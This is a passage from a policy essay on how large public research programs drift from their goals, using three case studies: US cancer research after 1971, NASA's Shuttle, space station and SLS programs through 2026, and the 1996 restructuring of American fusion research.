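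Taken literally, his remark is too strong, because by then drugs had cured many people with Hodgkin's disease, testicular cancer, some leukaemias and most childhood cancers. The idea behind the two proteins also eventually reached patients. Judah Folkman, the Boston surgeon who discovered that tumours recruit blood vessels, published his first paper on the subject in 1971, after repeated rejections. In February 2004 the FDA approved Avastin, which blocks the growth of those vessels. Adding it to chemotherapy extended median survival in advanced bowel cancer by 4.7 months. The gain was real but much smaller than the results in mice had led patients to hope.

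### Leaf's charge and the reply to it

Leaf published his critique in Fortune a month after Avastin's approval. He had developed Hodgkin's disease at 15 and survived after treatment in a National Cancer Institute trial. He estimated that Americans had spent close to $200 billion on cancer research since 1971, after inflation, counting taxes, donations and company money. The age-adjusted death rate from cancer was about the same as in 1950 and 1970, while the rate for heart disease had fallen by 59% since 1950.

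He explained this by saying that the search for knowledge had become "an end unto itself rather than the means to an end", which Merton called goal displacement. The institute gave most of its grants to scientists working on narrow mechanisms inside the cell. Leonard Zwelling, a research administrator at M.D. Anderson, said that nobody who wanted to cure cancer would reward people for having "little publications". Andy Grove, the chairman of Intel and a survivor of prostate cancer, compared the system to a Greek tragedy in which each person plays his part perfectly but the whole doesn't work. The breeders of drought-tolerant wheat in the invented province were in the same position.

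Leaf's most specific evidence concerns metastasis. He examined the institute's grants back to 1972 and found that less than 0.5% of the proposals focused primarily on it. Of the nearly 8,900 grants awarded the year before he wrote, 92% did not mention the word "metastasis". Isaiah Fidler, who studied the subject at M.D. Anderson, said the reason was that "it's tough" and the system did not reward people for doing tough things. He said reviewers were more comfortable with a focused proposal that named the antibody the applicant would use.

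Leaf's word count probably understates the attention metastasis received, because a grant on how cells stick to their neighbours may bear directly on metastasis without using the term. He also did not ask how many of the 150,855 mouse experiments were meant to lead to a treatment. But metastasis causes nine in ten cancer deaths, and even if his count missed four out of every five relevant proposals, their true share would still be under 2.5%. This mismatch is strong evidence of tractability substitution.

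Harold Varmus, who had shared a Nobel Prize for a 1976 discovery about cancer genes and then directed the NIH, gave Leaf the opposite view. He called cancer "a very tough set of problems" and said that in 30 years people had gone from almost complete ignorance of its causes to knowing a good deal. Leaf acknowledged that most of the experts he interviewed also thought research was on the right path. The disagreement is largely about timing. If understanding must come before cures, one would expect a flat death rate after 33 years, and someone who took Varmus's side could have said the same after 50. If a program's defenders can always say that the benefits are still on their way, the program needs some other way to find out whether it has gone wrong.

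### Why companies test drugs on the sickest patients

Leaf complained that companies tested new drugs on people in the last stages of cancer, when shrinkage is easy to see and a cure is almost impossible. The economists Budish, Roin and Williams examined why in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015) and found that the length of trials is a major reason.

A company normally has to show that its drug prolongs life, which takes much longer when most patients live for ten years than when most die within a year. Budish and colleagues compare two trials of prostate cancer treatments published in 2011. A private company paid for a trial in men whose cancer had spread, which followed them for a median of 12.8 months and took three years in all. The National Cancer Institute paid for a trial in men whose cancer had not spread, which followed them for a median of 9.1 years and took 18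 years.

The patent system makes long trials even less profitable. An American patent lasts 20 years, and a drug company usually files for it when it discovers the compound. If the trials take three years, the company has 17 years in which nobody may copy its drug, but if they take 18, it has only two. Budish and colleagues express this as the share of a drug's useful life during which the company holds a monopoly, with later years counting for less. Let *t* be the years spent on trials and *δ* the weight that society gives to each year compared with the one before, allowing for the risk that a better drug comes along. For a company that is as patient as society, the share is 1 − *δ*^(20 − *t*). If *δ* is 0.95, the company holds a monopoly for 58% of the drug's value when trials take three years and for 10% when they take 18. For a company less patient than society, the incentive to develop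 a drug falls even faster as trials lengthen.

To see whether companies behave this way, the three economists took all the trials in the National Cancer Institute's registry from 1973 to 2011, noted which patients each one enrolled, and matched them with survival records.

| Patients whom the trials enrolled | Share alive after five years | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer that had come back | Low (no exact figure) | 17,679 |
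| Cancer that had spread to distant organs | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Cancer that had spread nearby | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Cancer still in one place | About 70% | 6,083 |
| People in trials to prevent cancer | Does not apply | About 500 |

They then divided cancers into 201 groups by organ and stage. Groups with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had 8.7% fewer trials, and the pattern held after they adjusted for the number of patients.

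There may be fewer trials for patients with better prospects because early cancers are scientifically harder to treat, or because desperate patients will pay more. To check, Budish and colleagues used the fact that the FDA has long let companies test drugs for leukaemia and lymphoma by looking at blood and bone marrow. These measures respond quickly and, doctors generally agree, track survival closely, so trials can be short even when patients are expected to live a long time. Blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, and had no shortage of trials for patients with better prospects. Among patients expected to die soon, for whom the quicker test saves little time, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials, which makes it less likely that blood cancers are simply easier to study.

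Public funding also favoured cancers with lower survival, though less strongly than private funding did. For each 10-point rise in survival, the number of publicly funded trials fell by 8.6% and the number of privately funded trials by 13%. The private decline was therefore about 50% larger; the paper gives 35% because it divides the gap by the private figure. The comparison is limited because the registry names the sponsor for only about half the trials. Essentially all the trials with a known sponsor that lasted more than 20 years were publicly funded. The FDA had approved six drugs to prevent cancer, and each relied on either a publicly funded trial or a measure that could be observed sooner than cancer itself.

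The economists estimated how many years of life were lost to the delay. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved more for blood cancers than for others, and the gap was widest where patients already lived longest. If other cancers had kept pace, their five-year survival rates in 2003 would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average, or about one extra year of life per patient. For Americans diagnosed in 2003 alone, that is around 890,000 years of life, worth about $89 billion at $100,000 a year. This figure is very uncertain, with a range from $7 billion to $172 billion. It also includes the benefit of getting any drug sooner, so it overstates the loss caused by companies' short horizons alone.

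These results complicate the case against proxy measures. Blood counts and tumour shrinkage are both proxies for survival that save years of waiting. Research on blood cancers did well with its proxy because blood counts closely tracked how long patients lived. Companies had no proxy that worked for early cancers, so they had reason to treat dying patients. Mouse experiments gave quick, visible results and supplied plenty of candidate drugs to try.

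### What happened to the death rate

Long before Leaf, in a 1986 article in the New England Journal of Medicine, the statistician John Bailar and Elaine Smith argued that the best single measure of progress was the age-adjusted death rate from all cancers together. Because it had risen between 1950 and 1982, they concluded that the country was losing the war and called for a shift of emphasis from treatment to prevention. Bailar and Heather Gornik repeated the exercise in "Cancer Undefeated" (1997). They found that the rate was 6% higher in 1994 than in 1970, although it had fallen by 1% since 1991, and they called the effect of new treatments largely disappointing. Bailar's call to move two-thirds of the funds drew protests, and he conceded that the fraction was a "rubber number", according to The Cancer Letter's *In Aftermath of NEJM Article, Critic Bailar Declares The Defeat Of Cancer*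 (1997).

Bailar was right to measure progress by the death rate. The share of patients alive five years after diagnosis can rise even when nobody lives longer. For example, a man who dies of cancer at 70 does not count as a five-year survivor if his doctor found the cancer when he was 67, but he does if a screening test found it when he was 63. The American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026* (2026) also treats the death rate as the best measure, for this reason among others.

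By that measure, the trend reversed soon after Bailar's first article. The death rate peaked in 1991 and had fallen by 34% by 2023, which the society says has prevented about 4.8 million deaths. The small dip that Bailar and Gornik noticed in 1997 was the start of a decline that has lasted more than 30 years. Leaf was right that the rate in 2004 was close to that of 1970, but by then it had been falling for over a decade. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) credits the decline to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment, but still projects 626,140 American cancer deaths this year.

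Dividing the credit among those three is difficult, but the figures for particular cancers help. Lung cancer accounts for nearly half of the cancer deaths prevented between 1991 and 2021, according to *Maintaining momentum*, a history of lung cancer in the United States. Its death rate has fallen by more than 48% among men and about 33% among women. Most lung cancer comes from tobacco, so the decline in smoking probably deserves the largest share of the credit. The difference between the sexes supports this, because American men took up smoking earlier than women and gave it up earlier. Men also account for about two-thirds of the cancer deaths prevented since 1991, according to ScienceAlert (2026).

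The decline in smoking cannot fully explain the fall in cancer deaths, even for lung cancer. *Trends in Mortality Associated With Ischemic Heart Disease and Screenable Cancers* reports that lung cancer deaths among men fell by 2.3% a year from 1999 to 2011 and by 4.4% a year from 2012 to 2024. Smoking had already been declining for decades, so it is hard to see why its effect would nearly double so abruptly. The new lung cancer drugs of the 2010s more likely caused much of the change, and earlier detection probably contributed some.

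Screening matters most where doctors can find and remove a growth before it becomes dangerous. Deaths from cervical cancer had fallen by 79% by the time Leaf wrote, after the Pap smear came into use in the 1950s, so much of that decline had little to do with the Act. For breast cancer, mammograms and better drugs arrived over the same years, and nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

Treatment has made the clearest difference to people whose cancer has already spread, whose outlook had hardly changed when Leaf wrote. Five-year survival for melanoma that has spread rose from 16% to 35% in 25 years, and the Cancer Research Institute's *Cancer in 2026* (2026) credits checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that stop tumours from switching off immune cells. The institute is a charity that promotes and funds immunotherapy, so it has a stake in the claim, but screening is unlikely to explain longer survival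 once melanoma has spread.

Bailar was therefore right about what would save the most lives soonest. He underestimated treatment, though he could judge only the treatments of his own time. The results suggest that the largest gains came from persuading people not to smoke. The National Cancer Institute spent a small part of its money on that work.

### How much of the charge survives

Defenders of the institute can trace these drugs back to basic biology. Scientists found in the 1970s that mutated versions of normal genes cause cancer. This led others to look for the mutations behind particular cancers, and one result was Gleevec, a drug that blocks the signal from a single mutated gene in a rare leukaemia. Leaf accepted that Gleevec saves lives but doubted that it was much of a guide to treating common cancers, because most of them have five to ten things wrong at once. Checkpoint inhibitors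 came from work on the immune system, and few reviewers in 1971 would have chosen that work as the quickest route to treating melanoma.

This is a good answer to the accusation that the institute should have spent its biology grants on something else. It is also hard to call that research drift. In 1971 Congress heard the arguments for and against Farber's directed campaign, and chose to let scientists pick most of the projects. People who think the country needed Farber's campaign disagree with Congress's decision. Whether or not it was the right one, Congress made it openly, and wrote among its reasons for the Act that existing knowledge of cancer came from "broad advances across the full scope of the biomedical sciences".

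The defence has limits. Nobody can say how many of these discoveries would have come without the Act, since other funders, including charities and drug companies, paid for part of the work. The success of basic biology also does not justify the mouse grafts, which belonged to the half of the program that was supposed to turn discoveries into treatments. A scientist can learn how a gene works in a mouse even if the animal's tumour does not resemble a person's, but the resemblance is necessary when the mouse is used to decide which drugs to give to patients.

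The charge of drift holds up best for the use of mouse tumours. Researchers chose the mouse to find drugs for people and kept using it for decades after leading scientists knew that it poorly predicted how patients would respond. No official decided that shrinking tumours in animals was the institute's purpose. Journals, grant reviewers, companies and the FDA each had a reason to keep accepting results in mice, and nobody was responsible for checking those results against what happened to patients. The NIH and the FDA have only recently begun to move away from animal tests.

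Judging by Leaf's count, it is also fair to charge the institute with neglecting metastasis, since it was central to the purpose Congress had written down and ordinary review passed it over. The institute is less to blame for the lack of research on early cancers. Much of that comes from patent law and the FDA's demand for evidence of survival, neither of which the institute controls, and its own trials partly made up for what companies left out. The institute could have done more about the missing measures. Budish and colleagues found that a trustworthy quick test drew companies to patients they would otherwise have ignored, but no single company has much reason to pay for finding such tests, because its competitors would benefit just as much.

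## NASA after Apollo: programs kept alive by those who depend on them

Mouse tests lasted in cancer research partly because nobody had the job of checking them against patients. Human spaceflight has been checked often, but much of the work carried on even after auditors and two expert committees told NASA, the American space agency, that its programs would not achieve its goals. This was in large part because those who depended on the programs had their own reasons to keep them going.

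### How a vehicle comes to choose its missions

Apollo had a goal it could complete. President Kennedy asked in 1961 for a landing on the Moon before the end of the decade, two astronauts landed in July 1969, and the last crew left the Moon in December 1972. NASA still had its field centres, launch pads and contractors, spread over many states whose members of Congress voted on its budget.

When a program reaches its goal, or a president drops the goal, the engineers, factories and contracts remain. Shutting the program down would eliminate jobs and scatter skills that take years to rebuild, so officials and legislators look for new work that the same people can do, such as building a new vehicle. Planners then choose missions that the vehicle can fly, whereas in Apollo they chose the destination first and designed the rocket to reach it.

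A hypothetical example shows why even people who watch costs find such programs hard to stop. Suppose a rocket's factories and staff cost $2.5 billion a year whether or not anything flies, and each launch adds $0.5 billion. At one launch a year, each costs $3 billion. Now a rival company offers to fly the yearly mission for $1 billion. The official planning next year's mission knows that the government will pay the $2.5 billion anyway, so as long as the factories stay open, using the old rocket adds only $0.5 billion, half the rival's price. Closing the factories and hiring the rival would save $2 billion a year, but only Congress can decide that, and the members with factories in their districts care about it far more than the others do.

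### A Shuttle with nowhere to go

A hostile Washington Monthly account traced the Space Shuttle to a brainstorming session at NASA's Wallops Island site, held when public enthusiasm was fading and Congress had begun to ask questions. The magazine argued that at such moments officials stop building an agency to further a program and start "creating a program–any program–that will further the agency". The first version was a $15 billion Shuttle linked to a $14 billion space station. NASA meant the Shuttle to carry crews and supplies to the station and on to bases on the Moon and the planets.

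President Nixon approved only the Shuttle, in 1972, so NASA had a supply vehicle and no station to supply. NASA instead justified the Shuttle by arguing that a reusable craft would make spaceflight cheap, assuming nearly 50 flights a year at around $10 million each. The low cost per flight depended on flying that often, as in the invented example, but the Shuttle made only 135 flights between 1981 and 2011, four or five a year, and never more than nine in one year. Critics had warned before it flew that the talk of savings diverted attention from the Shuttle's purpose. They also expected NASA to use the Shuttle to justify a permanent station later, as a way of getting full value from the money already spent.

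The station idea returned under President Reagan. According to Reason's *The Space Station Nobody Wants*, a critic's history, senators asked his nominees to run NASA what its next big step would be, and James Beggs replied, "A space station," though he and his deputy had not yet decided what kind. Reagan announced the project in 1984 and wanted it finished by 1992. Congressional Research Service figures from 1994, reproduced by the American Institute of Physics, include an estimate of $8 billion and a later one of $27.3 billion, with completion in 2002.

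By 1993 it was harder to say what the space station was for. The Los Angeles Times' *Imperiled Space Station Puts NASA at Crossroads* reports that Senator Jim Sasser, who chaired the Senate Budget Committee, said NASA had shrunk the station until it was "of dubious scientific value". The Clinton White House demanded a cheaper design. Veggeberg reported in The Scientist that a panel under the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked with NASA on options costing $5 billion, $7 billion and $9 billion over four years. None of these budgets included the Shuttle flights needed to assemble the station. That June the House of Representatives voted to keep the station by a margin of one vote.

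### The self-licking ice cream cone

Pete Worden, an Air Force officer who worked on missile defence, gave the best-known description of this arrangement in a 1992 talk to astronomers, *On Self-Licking Ice Cream Cones*. A forum post with the same title reproduces the talk's central passages. The phrase "self-licking ice cream cone" has come to mean a system whose only purpose is to keep itself going.

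Worden's example was the Shuttle and the space station. NASA had designed the station so that only the Shuttle could build it, and the Shuttle's purpose was to build the station. The Shuttle also had to be improved for the job, with a new solid rocket motor to be made at a factory in the district of the House Appropriations Committee's chairman. Worden estimated that the two programs accounted for almost two-thirds of NASA's budget and tens of thousands of jobs. He put the cost of a Shuttle flight at $1 billion, nearly thirty times what was originally promised, after adjusting for inflation. Even if his figure was too high by half, a flight would still have cost more than ten times what was promised. At his figure, ten flights would have cost more than the most expensive station design of 1993, and assembly eventually took more than thirty.

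He was a partisan witness who wanted cheaper rockets and thought NASA stood in their way. He said NASA could not find $175 million, or 1.25% of its $14 billion budget, to develop a new, cheaper launch system because the appropriations committees had effectively cut such work to zero. The existing program was therefore harder to end than one that was merely wasteful, because it absorbed the money that would have paid for something better.

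Worden may not have invented the phrase "self-licking ice cream cone". A Way with Words' entry on it quotes a March 1992 Philadelphia Inquirer article in which a critic applies it to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence program whose successor Worden worked for. He may have applied to NASA a criticism that others had made of his own employer.

In 1990, an expert committee led by Norman Augustine, an aerospace executive, recommended that NASA phase out the Shuttle and thoroughly redesign the space station. NASA redesigned the station but flew the Shuttle for two more decades.

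### Constellation and the second Augustine committee

In 2003 the Shuttle Columbia broke up on its way home, killing seven astronauts. The next year President George W. Bush announced that NASA would retire the Shuttle once the International Space Station was complete and return astronauts to the Moon by 2020. This change of direction was openly argued, and it gave Constellation, the program that followed, a clear destination. The hardware still came from familiar suppliers. NASA chose a lengthened Shuttle booster as the first stage of Ares I, the rocket meant to launch the crew.

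By 2009 Constellation was so far behind that the Obama administration asked Augustine to lead another review. The Review of U.S. Human Spaceflight Plans Committee's *Seeking A Human Spaceflight Program Worthy Of A Great Nation* (2009) opens by saying that the whole program appears to be on an unsustainable trajectory. It attributes this to "the perilous practice of pursuing goals that do not match allocated resources". According to AIP, the committee found that the planned budget could support the station, other work in low Earth orbit and some technology for the future. Sending people any further was "not viable" on that budget, and meaningful exploration would slip well into the 2020s or beyond.

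The National Space Society's *Charting the path ahead* (2017) adds that Constellation's first mission might not have flown until 2019. According to an unpublished part of an independent study for the committee, another Moon landing was unlikely before 2028. The society mostly blames tight budgets, and this limits how much the constituency can explain. Still, the budget was short partly because NASA was paying to keep the Shuttle and the station going while it built their successors, and everything it might have dropped to free the money had defenders.

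The Augustine Committee preferred the Flexible Path, a plan in which astronauts would visit nearer and easier targets before attempting to land on Mars. *Augustine Committee Final Report* (Friedman, 2009) summarises the committee's view that this plan would get astronauts to Mars, the ultimate goal, sooner and more cheaply than the Moon program. The committee also thought that lower budgets had made Ares I less sensible than when NASA began it.

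### A rocket written into law

In 2010 President Obama proposed cancelling Constellation. Congress responded that autumn with the NASA Authorization Act of 2010, which ordered a heavy rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), and a crew capsule. Congress told NASA to extend or modify existing contracts, as far as practicable, to build the rocket, and to draw on the workforce, industrial base and components of the Shuttle and Ares I, including their engines and solid rocket motors. One stated reason was to limit what the government would owe firms for cancelled contracts. Critics soon called the rocket the Senate Launch System.

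Congress specified the rocket more precisely than its destination. President Obama had named an asteroid as the astronauts' next destination, and President Trump changed it to the Moon in 2017. The rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), continued under both plans. Congress had wanted it ready by the end of 2016, but it first flew in November 2022.

According to New Space Economy, a trade website, NASA in 2012 expected a Space Launch System launch to cost about $500 million, and ten years later its inspector general put the figure at $4.1 billion. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the later figure includes the Orion capsule and ground systems, but the rocket alone came to about $2.2 billion, still more than four times the early estimate.

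In 2015 Congress directed NASA to design a more powerful upper stage for SLS. The new stage could not fly from the existing launch platform, so NASA ordered a second platform. It also ordered a new adapter for carrying cargo beneath the capsule. By then many people depended on the program. NASA's Office of Inspector General has counted more than $26 billion of government property held by contractors for six programs in Artemis, the current campaign to return to the Moon.

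### What NASA cancelled in 2026

In February 2026 NASA announced that it would no longer upgrade SLS, and it stopped work on the upper stage, the adapter and the second platform. It also paused Gateway, a planned station in lunar orbit, and in April stopped work on HALO, the station's living quarters. In June the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026) reported that the combined value of the four contracts for this work had grown from nearly $2.8 billion to $5.9 billion, though NASA had not spent all of that money.

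| System | Early contract value | Value when NASA stopped work | First promised delivery | Delivery the inspector general projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration Upper Stage | $962 million | Almost $2 billion | March 2021 | November 2028 |
| Universal Stage Adapter | $131 million | Almost $353 million | August 2021 | May 2030 |
| Mobile Launcher 2 | $383 million | Almost $1.6 billion | March 2023 | December 2026 |
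| HALO | $1.3 billion | $1.9 billion | May 2025 | July 2031 |

The inspector general lists keeping the workforce on longer than planned among the reasons for the upper stage's growing cost. This corresponds to the yearly fixed cost in the invented example, which a delay adds to the bill without producing a launch. NASA also ordered the second launch platform before settling the requirements of the stage it was meant to serve. It signed a contract for HALO with a target launch date that, according to its own schedule analyses, it had less than a 1% chance of meeting.

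The inspector general's memorandum covers cost and schedule, not political motives, so it is weak evidence about why the work lasted so long. Much of the overrun came from bad management. NASA rated Boeing, which was building the upper stage, "unsatisfactory" in 2025, and gave Dynetics, which was building the adapter, the same rating. In its reply, NASA accepted that all four systems had run into serious trouble and called this a reason for simplifying the program. NASA objected that the projections relied on past performance under plans it had since abandoned.

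Meanwhile SLS flew again, carrying four astronauts on Artemis II, the first crewed flight round the Moon in more than fifty years. They splashed down on 10 April. Days later Jared Isaacman, who had become NASA's administrator in December, said the agency was "no longer in the business of attempting to please everyone", according to Space.com's *NASA's Artemis 2 moonshot was just the 'opening act'* (2026). His team had already moved the Moon landing from Artemis III to Artemis IV.

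On 23 October NASA (2026) confirmed that plan. Artemis III will stay in Earth orbit in 2027, where its crew will practise docking with landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin. Artemis IV will attempt the landing in 2028, which the study for Augustine's committee had given as the earliest likely date. *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026* (Cowing, 2026) reproduces the speech that Isaacman had prepared for the day. In it he promises an end to programs "too big to fail, too costly to succeed", and to compromises made for the constituency he calls "the lobby of suppliers".

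Both missions will still fly on SLS. Isaacman's reasoning is close to that of the official in the invented example, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *NASA отказалось от второй стартовой платформы SLS* (2026). He argues that postponing missions does not save money by itself, and that NASA can shed SLS's reputation as a $4 billion rocket by launching it more often. He wants at least one crewed flight a year, and eventually one every six to eight months, a pace for which he thinks one launch platform is enough.

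For the upper stage, NASA is considering a stretched version of Centaur V, which United Launch Alliance already makes for another rocket. It would take Orion closer to the Moon and so make the landers' job easier. The choice of stage affects where Orion and the landers can meet, so the vehicle is shaping the mission, but here, at least, NASA is changing the vehicle to help the mission. Isaacman has put the cost of the Moon base that replaces Gateway at about $20 billion over seven years, but Columbia Gorge News reported in June that NASA had given no total for its wider Moon-to-Mars program.

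Congress has not yet settled NASA's FY2027 budget. *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (Smith, 2026) reports that the White House asked for $18.8 billion and that appropriators in both chambers rejected the cut. The senators also want to use Mars Sample Return, a robotic science mission, as a proving ground for human exploration. Appropriators' support for NASA extends well beyond the rocket builders, since the House and Senate proposals would each restore billions of dollars that the White House wanted to cut from science.

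### The case for continuity

Defenders of these programs can reply that reaching the Moon was never the only goal. Apollo was part of a contest with the Soviet Union, and Kennedy's deadline served that contest. If governments send people into space to win prestige, keep a skilled industry and bind allies together, then keeping the flights going is part of what the public is paying for. On this view, Worden was wrong to treat it as a by-product.

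There is good evidence that these purposes are real. After the station narrowly survived in 1993, the Clinton administration brought in Russia as a partner, which gave the project diplomatic value that its experiments could not. Cowing (2026), in *"Lengthy Note" From Jared Isaacman To NASA*, reproduces a September letter in which Isaacman counts 72 signatories to the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring space. Some signatories had agreed to build parts of Gateway in exchange for astronaut seats, so pausing Gateway did diplomatic harm. Continuity also has political value. The Planetary Society (2026) notes in *The Space Advocate Newsletter, November 2026* that the Biden administration continued the shift towards the Moon without partisan fighting.

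The industrial argument is also serious. After the Shuttle retired in 2011, the United States could not launch its own astronauts and bought seats from Russia for nine years. Preserving suppliers through SLS does not fit the definition of drift well, because Congress debated the matter, voted, and openly named the industrial base in the 2010 law.

Prestige, industry and diplomacy are reasons to fly people into space, but they do not explain why NASA needed SLS to do it. SpaceX restored American crew launches in 2020 under a contract that paid for a service and left the design to the company. Prestige comes from flights, and SLS made two in its first three and a half years. If almost any spending satisfies a program's purpose, Congress also cannot use that purpose to tell whether the program is failing. The charge of drift still has force against SLS because Congress never said how much the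 industrial base was worth each year or how long a landing could be delayed to support it. The charge is stronger against the Shuttle and the space station program of the early 1990s, when each had become the main reason for the other.

Defenders of SLS can also point out that nothing else is ready. In March 2026 NASA asked companies for ways to carry people and cargo to a permanent base, and Isaacman said that none of the proposals could completely replace SLS and Orion by 2028 or 2029. He is probably right to keep flying them for a landing in 2028. But the lack of a replacement is a weaker defence of the previous fifteen years, because money spent on SLS was not available to develop one. Worden had made a similar complaint about the Shuttle in 1992.

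## Fusion power: a fixed goal on a shrinking budget

The United States began funding fusion research in secret in 1951, and the aim ever since has been to make electricity from the reaction that powers the Sun. Officials and legislators have several times announced a date for reaching that aim, but the necessary funding did not follow. This is almost the opposite of NASA's history, in which presidents changed the astronauts' destination several times while the rocket contracts continued.

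Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The nuclei repel one another, so they fuse only when they move very fast, which in practice means heating the fuel to more than 50 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei, and no solid container can hold it. A tokamak, a Soviet design, uses magnets to keep the plasma off the walls of a doughnut-shaped chamber. Other magnetic devices use different shapes. Inertial confinement instead uses lasers or particle beams to crush a small pellet of fuel. Physicists track progress with Q, the fusion power a device produces divided by the power used to heat its plasma. A working reactor needs a Q above 10, and the best tokamak result is about 0.6, according to Rowberg (2000) in *Congress and the Fusion Energy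 Sciences Program*, a history written for the Congressional Research Service.

### How a deadline narrows a program

When a research program's budget shrinks, a fixed deadline can push its managers to drop alternative designs. In a hypothetical fusion program, managers have promised a power plant in 20 years. They spend $400 million a year, with $300 million going to the leading design and $25 million to each of four others. Then the budget falls to $300 million. If they slow all the work equally, the plant arrives after about 27 years. If they drop the four other designs, they can still promise it in 20.

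Suppose the leading design has a 50% chance of producing a plant that an electricity company would buy, and each of the others has a 10% chance. Dropping the others cuts the chance that at least one design works from 67% to 50%. That loss doesn't appear in any schedule, whereas everyone who reads the budget would notice a seven-year delay. If the country badly needs the plant within 20 years, dropping the others may be the right choice. But if the budget falls again, to $200 million, the leading design alone will take 30 years. The managers will then still miss their date, and they will have no other designs to turn to.

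### Dates without the money

In 1976 the agency then in charge of energy research published a plan that could put fusion electricity on the grid by 2000 if the agency built a series of test machines on time. Three years later a House committee asked the new Department of Energy what this would cost. The department estimated $11.9 billion in 1981 dollars, with spending peaking at $700 million a year. Congress then passed the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980, which set targets of 1990 for an engineering test device and 2000 for a demonstration reactor.

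Rowberg's tables show what Congress actually appropriated for magnetic fusion, which includes the tokamak.

| Fiscal year | Appropriation | In 2000 dollars | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | $312 million | $815 million | Highest budget after inflation |
| 1981 | $394 million | $727 million | The 1980 Act became law |
| 1984 | $471 million | $739 million | Last year before a steep fall |
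| 1987 | $346 million | $495 million | Oil had become cheap again |
| 1990 | $331 million | $423 million | An expert panel proposed a new date, 2025 |
| 1995 | $373 million | $411 million | Last budget before the restructuring |
| 1996 | $244 million | $263 million | Congress ordered a new strategy |
| 2000 | $250 million | $250 million | Fusion counted as a science program |

Fusion budgets from 1981 to 2000 totaled about $5 billion in 1981 dollars, or 42% of the department's estimate for the twenty-year plan. In 2000 dollars, the plan would have cost about $22 billion, more than the $15.8 billion Congress spent on magnetic fusion in the half-century to 2000.

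*Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) contains the best-known complaint about this. Stephen Dean, who ran Fusion Power Associates, a group that promotes fusion, describes the program as declining from 1980. The table suggests that the decline started more slowly. In his first budget, President Reagan requested more money for fusion while cutting the request for renewable energy research by more than 60%, and after inflation the fusion budget stayed slightly above its 1980 level until 1984. It then fell by a third in three years. Meanwhile, the department had told Congress that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years away, and the energy crisis that had made the wait seem worthwhile was over.

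New target dates still followed. In 1990 a panel under Guyford Stever, a former presidential science adviser, told the department to aim for a demonstration power plant by 2025. The panel assumed the budget would rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996, about two and a half times what the program actually received then. In the Energy Policy Act of 1992, Congress set an earlier target, 2010, for demonstrating that commercial fusion electricity was practicable, but the department kept planning for 2025.

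### What the program gave up for its schedule

In the early 1960s, before the tokamak reached America, Congress twice told the Atomic Energy Commission to narrow its program by choosing among the five approaches it was pursuing. The commission refused, saying it was too early to pick the best. In 1974, 1978, 1979 and 1984, when the tokamak was well ahead, congressional committees asked for more work on alternatives to it.

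When funding levelled off in the 1980s, the department shut down a large facility for testing the magnetic mirror, a device that traps plasma between strong magnetic fields at either end. According to Dean, managers kept the tokamak program vigorous by taking money from other magnetic approaches, although many scientists thought the tokamak too complex and doubted that its electricity would be affordable. In 1990 the department drastically cut the remaining alternatives. It also limited basic plasma science to work that applied directly to fusion technology, and restricted work on improving the tokamak itself.

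These sacrifices did not keep the program on schedule. In the early 1990s the department cancelled the Compact Ignition Tokamak, the machine Stever's panel had counted on to produce a self-heating plasma. Since Congress approved the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor in the mid-1970s, the country had built no large new fusion machine of the kind the schedule required. Like the invented program, the fusion program gave up its alternatives to protect a date and then could not meet the date anyway.

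### The restructuring of 1996

In the summer of 1995, a panel of President Clinton's science advisers recommended removing energy milestones, such as a demonstration power plant, from the fusion program. Congress cut the budget by about a third and told the Department of Energy to rebuild its strategy around fusion science and alternative approaches. AIP's *Fusion Energy Advisory Committee Meets* (1996) reports a cut from $357.2 million to $244.1 million, while other sources start from a somewhat higher 1995 figure. Rowberg's text mistakenly gives the cut as 40%, though his own table shows 34%.

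The department's advisory committee met in January 1996 to work out a response. Its chairman, the physicist Robert Conn, called the budget "a de facto decision to end U.S. leadership" in fusion. Michael Knotek, who led the strategy subcommittee, said the country would be at best a junior partner to Europe and Japan. Another participant found it "stunning" that the United States had decided to depend on other nations. The committee nevertheless endorsed the new mission and goals unanimously.

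In August the U.S. Department of Energy's *Strategic Plan for the Restructured U.S. Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (1996) made the change official. The program would now advance plasma science, fusion science and fusion technology, which the department described as "the knowledge base needed for an economically and environmentally attractive fusion energy source". The program had no date for a power plant. The department called the previous strategy "highly unrealistic" and said funding levels had forced "a premature narrowing of the program to the tokamak approach". It would decide which projects to start and end mainly by peer review, much as the NIH already did.

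To pay for the new work, the department had to close one of its three main tokamaks. It chose the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, the largest American fusion machine, and planned to run it for at least half of fiscal 1997 to finish the most important experiments. The reactor and its European counterpart had produced more than 10 million watts of fusion power. The advisory committee had recommended the closure but warned that ending the experiments too early would lose scientific opportunities that might not return for a long time. Operations ended in 1997. The two remaining tokamaks, in San Diego and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, were smaller but gave researchers more control over the shape of the plasma.

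The department revived work on the alternatives on a modest scale. It planned to spend about $20 million over three years on a new Princeton experiment with a more compact tokamak, and to raise funding for basic plasma science at universities to $10 million a year. It also promised more money for theory and for several small experiments on other designs. But it ended the Tokamak Physics Experiment just as the machine was ready for construction, lost many scientists and engineers, and deferred developing hardware needed only for power production, such as equipment for demonstrating critical nuclear processes.

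The Department of Energy had built the plan around a constant $255 million a year, but Congress gave the program $232.5 million in the first year. In 1998 Congress ordered the department to leave ITER, the international project to build a much larger tokamak, and moved the fusion program from the department's energy account to its science account.

### Was the narrowing or the new mission the drift?

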